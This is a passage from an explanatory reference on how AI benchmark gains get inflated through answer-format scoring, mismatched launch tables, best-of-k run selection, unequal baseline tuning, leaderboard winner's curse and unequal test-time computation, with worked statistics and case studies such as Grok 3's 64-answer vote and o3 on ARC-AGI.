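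Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the effect of answer format directly, using four pairs of published models. Each pair consisted of a base model with about 7 billion parameters and a version of it after reinforcement learning. On one science question, both models in a pair chose the right option, but the base model gave it in an ordinary sentence while the trained model used mathematical typesetting to put it in a box. A scoring program that reads only boxes would mark the base model wrong.

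Lyu scored the same answers to three multiple-choice tests in two ways. With scoring programs from public code, the average gain from training was 22.5 points. With a program that accepts answers in either format, it was 4.0 points, so 82% of the apparent gain came from the format. When language models read the answers instead, the share was 77%. No model was run again, so this method avoids comparing scores from two set-ups.

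Lyu chose the prompts and ran some of the scoring programs on tests that the programs' authors hadn't used them for, so the 82% doesn't correct anyone's published results. It also doesn't hold for every model and test. Format accounted for almost none of the gain in a pair with 32 billion parameters and different training. The same was true of the smaller models on MATH-500, where both versions boxed nearly all their answers with Lyu's prompts. The low starting score in *Spurious Rewards* therefore need not come from format. However, Lyu reports that in another of the seven papers, where the model was trained on a single problem, a reward for format alone recovered most of the improvement.

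### Launch tables with several sources

A developer launching a model usually has no single experiment that tested all the rival models, so it assembles a table of their scores from separate sources. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models in the first days of September 2026, and *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared their launch tables. Many numbers reappeared unchanged in other companies' tables, but some that should have matched did not.

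| Test and model | Anthropic's table | Google's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench (office workflows), Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | – | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench (office workflows), GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | – | 46.7% |

Each row covers a single model, so the differences must come from how the companies ran or scored the tests. Marie suggests that they used different benchmark versions, harnesses, tools, budgets or scoring rules, or some combination.

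Opus 5's score on OSWorld 2.0 depends heavily on the scoring rule. Anthropic's results, reproduced in Tabbit's *Claude Fable 5.1 Official Release* (2026), give it 75.4% with partial credit for unfinished tasks and 39.6% without. Meta's figure of 68.3% is far too high to be a score without partial credit under Anthropic's conditions, so a different version of the tasks or different tools may explain why it is below 75.4%. The lower figure could have made Meta's new model, Muse Spark 1.3, look about 7 points better relative to Opus 5. Opus 5 still led on that test in Meta's table, according to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), so the choice of figure did not change which model ranked higher.

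On AutomationBench, Meta chose the less flattering baseline for its own model. Tenten gives Muse Spark's score as 49.4%. Meta listed Opus 5 at 50.3%, which put Muse Spark 0.9 points behind. If Meta had copied Anthropic's figure of 26.9% for Opus 5, Muse Spark would have appeared to lead by 22.5 points. A table with scores from several sources can therefore be fair to rivals.

The danger is greater for readers who combine the tables themselves. OpenAI's launch page gave GPT-6 Astra 41.4% on AutomationBench, while Meta gave Muse Spark 49.4%. But OpenAI gave Sol 18.1%, and Meta gave it 46.7%. Astra therefore beat Sol by 23.3 points in OpenAI's table, and Muse Spark beat it by 2.7 in Meta's. Using Sol as a common reference suggests that Astra is the stronger model, although its raw score is lower. The size of its lead is unknown, because a 20-point gain may be easier to achieve on one version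 of the test than on another. Sol also scored 60% on Artificial Analysis's version, its fourth score on a test of the same name.

A predecessor's score can also be low for reasons that have little to do with its ability. Anthropic reported that AutomationBench scores rose from 17.1% for Claude Fable 5 to 31.4% for Fable 5.1, which Vellum calls the largest relative jump in the table. Vellum also notes that Fable 5 scored zero wherever its safeguards intervened, so some of the 14.3-point gain may come from fewer interventions. Fable 5.1 led Opus 5 by only 4.5 points.

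### What the developers disclose

Google gives the most detail about where its numbers come from. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), published in May for Gemini 3.5 Flash, states that rivals' scores were reported by their own developers, and lists the exceptions for each test. Google ran every model itself on one test of long documents. For the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, it took rivals' scores from the public leaderboard and limited the comparison to the default harness. For another coding test, SWE-Bench Pro, it ran Gemini in an internal version of its own harness but used the scores that rivals' developers reported. Marie reports that the September notes for Gemini 3.8 Flash follow the same approach and cite Anthropic's announcement as the source of the 75.4% for Opus 5. Readers have to look for this information because the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026),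 refers to a separate page for the methods.

Meta's rule for choosing baseline scores favours its rivals. In its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, which covers the first model in the series, Meta says it will report the higher of the rival's own score and the score from Meta's rerun. For coding tests and agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task in many steps, Meta uses the rival's figure and runs the model only if there isn't one. It admits that its tools and prompts may not suit other companies' models. On one test of reading screenshots, Meta left out Grok 4.2's score because it suspected that the model was giving coordinates in a different format. Including the low score would have made Muse Spark look better. For version 1.3, according to Tenten, Meta chose the highest comparable score from its own runs, official leaderboards and rivals' reports.

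Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 has a shorter general policy. It says that figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers' published results or public leaderboards, and that Anthropic ran some of the tests itself. The description is accurate enough, but a reader can't use it to trace a particular number.

Marie infers the sources of OpenAI's table from matching figures. The row for Terminal-Bench 4.0 repeats four scores from Anthropic's table and adds one from Google's, and a row for a general knowledge test repeats three more. These matches are strong evidence that OpenAI did not test all the rival models itself, but weaker evidence that it copied from Anthropic, because one of the four scores is for OpenAI's own Sol. Both companies may have taken the four scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

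### When quoting a rival is fairer

Marie does not object to reusing published scores, and argues that quoting a score can be better than running a competitor in an unfamiliar or poorly tuned set-up. A developer knows its own model well and wants it to score highly, so its published figure is often harder to beat than anything an outsider would get. A gain measured from that figure may even understate the improvement. The reinforcement-learning papers support this argument, since several would have had stronger baselines if they had quoted the scores in Alibaba's releases.

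But this works only if the quoted score comes from the same version of the test, with the same scoring rule. The new model must also not have had more attempts, more time or better tools than the rival. The score should be the best one available now, since a rival's launch-day figure can go out of date, as GCN's did. Meta's practice of taking the higher score protects rivals from a poor rerun, but if the two scores come from different versions of a test, the higher score may just come from the easier one.

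The coding test DeepSWE comes close to meeting these conditions. Every model on its public leaderboard runs in the same simple harness. Tenten reports that Meta used this harness for Muse Spark and took rivals' scores from the leaderboard. Muse Spark's 75.4% is therefore fairly comparable with the 74% scored by the two leading rivals, but Meta gave no uncertainty range for this lead of about one point. Meta also ran Muse Spark at a maximum reasoning setting that customers could not yet use.

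A developer can check whether copied scores are comparable by rerunning one or two of the models in its own set-up. Anthropic did this for Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific research tasks. Opus 5 scored 30.0% on the public leaderboard and 29.0% in Anthropic's run, while Fable 5 scored 21.4% and 24.7%. According to Tabbit, Anthropic considered both differences to be within the noise, and it used its own results in the launch table. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, which is 27.9 points above Anthropic's result for Fable 5 and 31.2 above the leaderboard's. The same check on AutomationBench would have shown that one company's 26.9% and another's 50.3% were not comparable.

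## Unequal tuning and selection of the best run

A research team that runs both the new method and the baseline itself, in the same software, instead of copying scores can still report a false gain by running the new method more times. Scores vary from run to run because training involves random numbers and language models generate text partly at random. If a team runs its own method ten times and compares the best result with a single run of the baseline, it will usually find an improvement even if the two methods are equally good.

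### How much the best of k runs gains

Suppose each run's score comes independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. One run scores below μ + xσ with probability Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best of k runs is below that level only if all k runs are, which has probability Φ(x)^k. Differentiating this gives the density of the best score, and its mean is

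expected best of k = μ + e_k σ, with e_k = ∫ x · k φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx,

where φ is the normal density. The table gives e_k for several values of k, and the resulting gain if σ is 1.5 points.

| Runs (k) | e_k | Gain over a single run, σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |

Comparing the best of ten runs with a single baseline run therefore gives a gain of 2.3 points even if the new method is no better. Most of this effect comes from the first few runs, since another 90 add only 1.5 points. If the baseline is also the best of j runs, the false gain is (e_k − e_j)σ, which is 1 point for ten runs against three and zero on average when both sides get the same number.

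In practice the runs are rarely equally good, because researchers change settings between them. If the variants' true quality has standard deviation τ and the random error has standard deviation σ, the best of k appears e_k√(τ² + σ²) above the average variant, and only a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real. With ten variants and τ and σ both equal to 1.5 points, the winner looks 3.3 points better than average but is really 1.6 points better. The rest is luck and would disappear on a new test.

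The real 1.6-point improvement can still mislead, because it comes from searching for good settings, and the baseline might have improved as much with the same search. Unequal effort therefore inflates a comparison in two ways, through luck and through tuning, which need different remedies.

### Gains smaller than the noise

Luck affects scores most on small tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested small open models that other teams had retrained to reason better. One of the tests was AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, so each correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. They ran every model on it ten times, using the same software throughout and the best settings for each model.

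Nine of the models were versions of DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B trained with further reinforcement learning. The original averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. By the formula above, the best of ten runs of the original would average about 36%. Only two of the nine retrained versions averaged more than that, FastCuRL (36.3%) and DeepScaleR (37.0%).

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested the three models, which scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, and found no significant improvement on any test. Of the nine versions, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across tests. Two of the others were designed to give shorter answers, so there was no reason to expect higher scores from them.

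Different software or settings could also explain the higher scores, so these results don't prove that the original teams picked their best runs. The other versions may also have improved by a few points, since tests this small can miss a gain of that size. The same procedure did find large gains elsewhere. Reinforcement learning raised one model that had not yet learned to follow instructions from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, although Alibaba's own instruction-trained version scored 82.9%.

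Measurement error is also large when a language model does the grading, as it does on many tests of open-ended answers. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used 350,000 such judgments to estimate the smallest difference between two systems that each benchmark can reliably detect. These differences ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Anand also converted 60 improvements from published papers to the same scale and found a median of 0.28 points, which is below that range.

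Most of the 60 came from benchmarks that Anand had not measured, so the comparison is only rough. A direct comparison is possible on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation tasks with a detection limit of 0.54 points. All 17 published MT-Bench gains were smaller than that, with a median of 0.17. The limit comes from a general-purpose scoring guide and a panel of nine judges, one of them deliberately weak. Switching to MT-Bench's own scoring instructions lowered the limit only slightly, so the result probably doesn't depend on the choice of guide.

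A gain below the detection limit may be real, but choosing the best of a few equally good systems can also produce one. A limit of 0.54 implies an error of about 0.19 points in each system's score. The best of three equally good systems would then score about 0.16 points above average, which is almost the median MT-Bench gain. Close variants of one model probably share some of their errors, so the developer might need more than three to get a gain that large. Readers usually can't check for this selection, because only about a fifth of the papers Anand audited state whether the evaluation was repeated.

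### Selection by a whole field

A leaderboard selects the best run even if every team submits only once. The top system is likely to be both good and lucky, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks with results for 173 systems. They repeatedly ranked the systems on a random sample of about 270 tasks and compared the winner's score on that sample with its score on all 500. The average excess, scaled down to allow for the smaller sample, estimates how much luck inflates the top score.

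The estimated correction for first place was 0.9 points, which lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. If all 173 systems had been equally good and their errors independent, the formula would have given about 5 points. The estimate is much lower because most systems are clearly weaker than the leaders and because systems tend to succeed on the same tasks. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

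The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and Xu and colleagues note that seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. These small increases may still be about right, because each previous record was also a winner's score that included some luck. But margins this small leave the order of the leading systems uncertain, and the same analysis puts 13 of them in a single top group.

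### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

Selection is harder to see when the losing attempts stay private. Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers, asks which is better and turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected samples of these contests between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A developer could see how each variant did and publish only the best. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

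"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested how much a developer can gain on Chatbot Arena by submitting several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different candidates for a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the difference between the two copies was ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped, and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. The point about noise is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who may keep the higher of two scores gains from noise. The copies had intervals of roughly 20 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 10 points,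 and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above their average.

Singh and colleagues claimed a larger effect from a simulation, but they give its size as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, attributes the result entirely to the variance assumed in the simulation and reports negligible differences among 50 simulated identical submissions. This is a strong objection because the gain is e_k times σ, so the result depends on the σ assumed. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants needs a σ of about 27, well above the noise in the experiment with identical copies. For σ to be that large, the variants would have to differ in quality, and part of the winner's lead would then be real. Singh and colleagues had no access to the final scores of Meta's private variants, so how much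 Meta benefited from them is unknown.

The leaderboard has since changed how it treats private tests. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, developers may still test several variants before a release, but a score from anonymous testing stays preliminary until the released model has received enough fresh votes. Fresh votes remove the luck from the winner's score, but a developer with 27 candidates still has a better chance of finding a strong one than a developer with two.

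### Tuning only one side

Much of the best evidence on unequal tuning comes from research on optimisers, the rules by which training adjusts a model's parameters. AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for training language models, and many papers have claimed that a new one is 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives against AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

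"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" found that AdamW, the optimizer usually used as the baseline, was badly tuned. Several earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the model, made AdamW up to twice as fast. That gain is as large as most of the speed-ups claimed for the optimizers meant to replace it.

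Wen and colleagues then tuned every optimiser in the same way. They changed one setting at a time and kept any change that clearly improved the model's predictions, until nothing else helped. They measured each alternative optimiser's speed by how much training text AdamW needed to match its result. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage fell to about 1.1 times. At that size, models trained with the new optimisers did no better on standard benchmarks than those trained with AdamW.

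The results for Soap, one of the new optimisers, support their explanation. Soap's developers were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. But tuning the baseline isn't always enough. Sophia's developers had also looked for AdamW's best learning rate, and still claimed that Sophia was twice as fast. Their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made a much lower learning rate look best for AdamW. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage over AdamW on models below half a billion parameters.

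Giving both methods the same settings is also unfair. Weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, works best at about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value will handicap at least one of them. In one of the larger tests, doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value eliminated its lead over a rival.

The study tested models only up to 1.2 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models, and the developers of one large model, Kimi K2, did adopt a variant of the optimiser Muon. A parallel study by Semenov and colleagues ranked the new optimisers differently, which Wen and colleagues attribute mainly to that study's smaller batches of training text. The ranking of the new optimisers is therefore less certain than the finding that their lead over AdamW had been exaggerated.

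Fine-tuning research has the same problem. LoRA adapts a large model by training only a small set of added parameters, and researchers have proposed dozens of variants meant to improve on it. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compares ten LoRA methods after tuning each one and finds that plain LoRA often matches or beats the newer versions. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), based on more than 3,000 experiments on 22 tasks, also concludes that well-tuned LoRA can match or outperform most of its variants.

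These findings repeat older ones. In 2017, Melis and colleagues reported that a well-tuned older network beat newer language models, and in 2018 Lucic and colleagues found that most image generators of the time scored about the same after enough tuning. Schmidt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about optimisers in 2021.

### Fresh test items

Rerunning a model on the same questions averages out the luck in its answers, but it doesn't correct for picking a version that happens to suit those questions. If a team picks the version that best suits 30 particular problems, that version will do well on them every time, and only testing it on new questions can reveal this. The table compares gains on AIME 2024 with gains on AIME 2025, calculated from the averages that Hochlehnert and colleagues report for each retrained model and its starting model.

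| Retrained model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker (7B) | 18.2 | 18.7 |
| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| FastCuRL (1.5B) | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| STILL-3 (1.5B) | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Oat-Zero (7B) | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| LIMR (7B) | 10.0 | −0.9 |

OpenThinker learned from worked solutions written by a stronger model, while the other five used reinforcement learning. The gains of OpenThinker and DeepScaleR carried over to the new 2025 questions, but those of Oat-Zero and LIMR vanished. The 2025 questions were harder, and the starting model for Oat-Zero and LIMR answered fewer than three of the 30 correctly, so some real progress may not have shown up. But a reader who saw only the 2024 column would have ranked LIMR above DeepScaleR.

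When new questions aren't available, a team can set some aside before tuning starts. This matters especially when software does the tuning by trying many prompts on benchmark questions and keeping the one that scores highest. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to report the result. The software first picks a shortlist of prompts. The team then splits a separate pool of questions at random, uses one part to choose among the prompts and the other to score the chosen prompt, and averages the scores over many such splits. In experiments with eleven open models, the winning prompt's original score could be too optimistic, and correcting it could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped at all.

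Their main experiments give every prompt on the shortlist some weight and favor higher-scoring prompts only slightly. Under their formula, a prompt that scores 70% gets about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 60%. The resulting figure is close to the shortlist's average, so it may understate what a user would get from deploying the best prompt.

### Paired comparisons

When two models answer the same questions, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right help show which model is better. In the example from the start of this reference, a new model scores 72% and a competitor 70% on 500 questions. Suppose the new model alone is right on 30 questions, the competitor alone is right on 20, and they agree on the other 450. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives their difference a standard error of 2.9 points. Comparing the models question by question halves this to 1.4, because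 questions that are easy or hard for both no longer add noise. A 95% interval for the lead then runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points.

The lead is still inconclusive. If the two models were equally good, the new one would win at least 30 of the 50 disputed questions about 10% of the time. If a developer tried ten such models and their results were independent, the chance of at least one lead this large would be about 65%. A paired interval is therefore valid without adjustment only if the developer picked the model before looking at the test. Otherwise the threshold has to be stricter, in proportion to the number of models tried.

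Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, applied this idea to an AI system that repeatedly modifies its own work. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest land, and an acceptance rule decided whether to adopt one. All rounds used the same evaluation examples. Under rules modelled on existing systems, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not improvements when the team checked them on 50,000 other examples.

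Their own rule counts the examples that only the old version gets right and those that only the new version gets right, and it requires stronger evidence as the number of rounds grows. The language model is told only whether a change was accepted, not how it scored, which limits how far later proposals can adapt to the evaluation set. None of the changes accepted under this rule was a false improvement, and the final program was within 0.04 points of the best result from any other rule. However, this was one task with thousands of evaluation examples, and a rule this strict would reject nearly every change on a benchmark with 30 questions.

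### Why equal budgets are not neutral

The obvious remedy for unequal tuning is to give every method the same tuning budget. Hayler, Flöge and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning*, tried roughly this with RelArena-α, released in August 2026. It compares methods that make predictions from databases of linked tables, such as whether a customer will stop buying. The team gave each method a fixed number of tuning trials, chosen so that the methods would use roughly similar amounts of computing.

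One method, RelGNN, did far worse in RelArena-α than in its published results, with its rating on a chess-style scale falling from 1949 to 1503. GraphSAGE, an older baseline that was originally run without tuning, rose slightly from 1691 to 1714. RelGNN thus went from 258 points ahead of GraphSAGE to 211 behind.

RelGNN's published settings vary in nine ways, which allows more than 25,000 combinations, but RelArena-α gave it ten trials. Hayler and colleagues believe that this small tuning budget is the main reason for the drop. They also had to write their own training code because RelGNN's developers hadn't released theirs, and they accept that this may have contributed. Another method, RelGT, fell by about 200 points even though they closely followed its developers' code and tuning procedure, so causes other than the budget can evidently produce large differences too.

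The published RelGNN score is also hard to interpret because its developers have not explained how they found their settings. Readers cannot tell how many attempts the score took or how much of it is luck. Hayler and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since their company makes TabPFN-Rel, which ranks first among the methods tuned under the shared rules. TabPFN-Rel needs only three trials to cover all its settings.

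Even when two methods get equal tuning budgets, the size of the budget can decide which one wins, so no single budget is neutral. Suppose method A averages 70 across its possible settings with a standard deviation of 1, and method B averages 68 with a standard deviation of 3. If we compare each method's best trial, A leads by an average of 2 points with one trial each and 0.3 with three, but B leads by 1.1 with ten and 2 with 27.

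Equal numbers of trials may still take different amounts of time. In RelArena-α, RelGT took over eight hours per task on average with up to nine trials, while RelGNN took 73 minutes with ten. Neither the number of trials nor the running time includes the months that developers may have spent finding good default settings before the comparison.

Reporting performance at several budgets is more informative. Zhang and colleagues define the quantity to plot as a method's expected score on new questions after tuning with budget B. A user who can run ten trials reads the curve at ten, where RelGNN's low rating may be right, and a company that can run a thousand reads it at a thousand. The curve need not take much more work than a single comparison. If a team tries settings at random and saves every result, it can take random subsets of each size, pick the best setting in each by validation score,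 and average those settings' scores on new questions.

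## Unequal computation while answering

A trained model can usually score higher if it uses more computation on each question, either by reasoning for longer before answering or by answering several times and combining the results. If only the new model gets this extra computation, the reported gain includes its effect. Picking the best of several training runs also uses repeated attempts, but here a single model makes several attempts at each question.

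### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Under single-attempt scoring, often written pass@1, the model answers each question once. In its notes for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Google defines this as allowing no majority voting or parallel test-time compute. Google also averages several trials on small benchmarks, which makes a score more reliable but doesn't raise it on average.

Majority voting, written cons@k for "consensus", takes the most common of k answers. Any-of-k scoring, written pass@k, gives credit if at least one of the k answers is right. In best-of-k with a selector, a program or a second model picks which of the k answers to submit.

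Suppose every question has two possible answers and a model is right 60% of the time, independently on each attempt. It wins a vote of five if it is right three, four or five times, which has probability

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

The probability that at least one of the five answers is right is 1 − (0.4)⁵ = 0.990. If a selector finds a right answer in 80% of the cases where there is one, the score is 79.2%. A developer could therefore report 60%, 68.3%, 79.2% or 99.0% for the same model.

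The gains differ if some questions are harder than others. The last column of the table shows a model that is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, which still averages 60%.

| Scoring rule | Every question at 60% | Half at 90%, half at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Majority of five | 68.3 | 57.7 |
| Best of five, selector 80% reliable | 79.2 | 73.3 |
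| Any of five | 99.0 | 91.6 |

Voting lowers the second model's score because it makes the model more consistent, including in its mistakes on the hard half. Voting tends to help more when there are many possible answers, since the wrong ones split the vote. For example, answers on the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the right one can win with 30% of the votes if the wrong ones are scattered.

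An any-of-k score is useful when there is a way to check which answers are right, such as a proof checker for formal proofs. Without one, the user gets k answers and can't tell which to trust.

Even single-attempt scores can involve very different amounts of computation if the models ran at different reasoning-effort settings.

### Grok 3 and the 64-answer vote

xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports that the reasoning version of Grok 3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME questions at "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", which means a majority vote over 64 answers. xAI's chart showed such majority-vote scores beside rivals' single-attempt scores. Data Phoenix's news article *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives both kinds of score for Grok.

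| Model | Single attempt | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini (high effort) | 86.6 | not shown |

With the vote, Grok 3 is 6.7 points ahead of o3-mini. With a single attempt it is 9.3 points behind, so voting adds 16 points to its score. The chart doesn't show which model would have scored higher if both had used voting. The single-attempt gap is only about three AIME questions, so it doesn't firmly establish which model was better.

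xAI did disclose the vote, both in the text and by using the term cons@64. But the text doesn't give the single-attempt score, and it goes on to report 84.6% on a science test and 79.4% on a coding test without giving the number of attempts. OpenAI had published 64-answer votes too, in its 2024 announcement of o1. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* quotes the caption, which explains that solid bars show single attempts and shaded regions show the vote. That format is fair as long as readers compare solid bars with solid bars.

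Grok 3 mini led on other tests even without voting. According to the news report *Grok 3 Scales Up*, the model in its usual mode beat o3-mini at high effort on the previous year's AIME and on the same science and coding tests, and extra computation widened the lead. xAI could have made a good case for its smaller model using only single-attempt scores.

### The o3 that OpenAI announced and the one it released

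OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it the following April. The announcement included a result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that OpenAI claimed a score of more than 25%, when most rival models scored around 2%. o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025.

Extra computation is a likely reason for the difference. OpenAI's December chart showed two scores for o3, one under 10% and one over 25%, and didn't explain the higher one. If the lower score was for a single attempt, Epoch's result roughly confirms it, and that is the score to compare fairly with the rivals' 2%. The difference could also have arisen because OpenAI tested a pre-release version of the model, or because Epoch changed the set of problems before running its own test.

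Epoch AI now publishes its test conditions in detail. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that a model can run Python code, use up to 1,000,000 tokens per question and submit one answer. Epoch also discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. In June 2026 Epoch released an update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, so earlier o3 scores are unreliable measures of ability, however much computation the model used.

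The record is much better for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people and were hard for AI. The nonprofit ARC Prize tested the December version of o3 at two levels of computation that OpenAI chose. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger run used about 172 times as much computation for 11.8 more points. Dividing the published token counts by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both runs, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer reasoning in each one.

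At a later price of $80 per million tokens, the smaller run cost $26 per task and the larger one $4,560. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task to solve the same kind of puzzle.

The released o3 scored much lower on the same 100 private tasks. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI had told ARC Prize that the computation used in December was not available in the product. But the released o3 was also a different model, tuned for chat, and the December version had trained on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks. The effects of these differences can't be separated, so the drop from 75.7% to 53% doesn't measure the effect of computation alone.

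At high effort, the released model returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard because too few answers had come back. The 82% probably overstates the model's accuracy on the full set, since it did better on the tasks that finished first. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%. If OpenAI had advertised the 82%, the product would have looked almost as good as the December version.

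The released model was still a large advance on GPT-4o, which had scored 5%. A reader of the December results could have expected a gain of 71 or 83 points over GPT-4o, but the released model's best complete result was a gain of 48 points.

### Score and cost in autumn 2026

ARC Prize responded to o3 by requiring every reported result to include efficiency, such as the cost of the run. Readers can check some recent gains using the costs per task on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The table uses version 5 of the index and standard prices.

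| Model and setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | $7.68 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59 | $7.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 65 | $26.54 |

Google charges the same price per token for Carbon and Argon, and Artificial Analysis found that they cost almost the same per task. Carbon's 9-point lead over Argon is therefore close to a gain under equal conditions, at least in computation. Fable leads Carbon by 6 points but costs 3.4 times as much per task. Some of that lead may come from a better model and some from using more computation per task. A score for Fable at about $8 per task would help show how much comes from each.

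Scores can also understate an improvement when they leave out cost. Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting is comparable to Carbon in overall score, but it uses 173,000 output tokens per task to Carbon's 123,000 and costs $10.04. In November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis (2026) describes as a small gain over Carbon at about 17% lower cost, a saving that a table of scores would omit.

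Costs are comparable only within one version of the index. Argon's cost per task at standard prices rose from $3.98 to $7.68 with the October revision, although the price per token hadn't changed. Cost is also an imperfect measure of computation, since a company can cut its prices without changing the model.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in September 2026, clearly used more computation than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives it 59 on an older version of the index, 3 points above Gemini 3.7 Flash. Output tokens per task rose by an average of 30% across the index. The cost per task rose by about 40% to $0.58, although the price per token was unchanged.

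The 3-point gain is therefore at equal prices per token but not at equal computation. How much of that gain would remain at equal cost is unknown without a score for 3.7 Flash at about $0.58 per task or for 3.8 Flash at about $0.41. Using the same effort setting for both wouldn't ensure equal cost, since "high" can mean more tokens in one model than in another. A customer who can't make 3.7 Flash think for longer gets all 3 points by upgrading, but pays 40% more per task.

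Google DeepMind warns in the model card that 3.8 Flash might use more tokens to maximise performance, and Google's developer documentation suggests a lower effort level or 3.7 Flash when efficiency is the main concern. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), the earlier Gemini 3 Flash Preview used more than twice as many tokens as Gemini 2.5 Flash but was still the cheapest model to run at its level. New models don't always use more tokens. In *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, Google DeepMind advertises a 17% reduction in output tokens compared with 3.5 Flash, so comparing only the two models' scores would leave out part of the improvement.

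### Teams of models at equal budgets

Multi-agent systems make the problem worse because they multiply the number of calls to a model. Several copies of a model might debate an answer, or one might plan while another acts and a third checks the work. Five copies that debate for three rounds make 15 calls, and they also process one another's messages. Comparing such a system with one call to the same model mixes the effect of the extra computation with any benefit from collaboration.

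Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies. Five compared teams with both a single answer and a combination of several independent answers, usually by a vote. The teams beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they did no better than the combined answers. In one study, a single model averaged 67.0%, a debate among five copies 71.5% and a vote of five 74.7%. The vote used the answers the five copies gave before debating, so the debate added computation and lowered accuracy.

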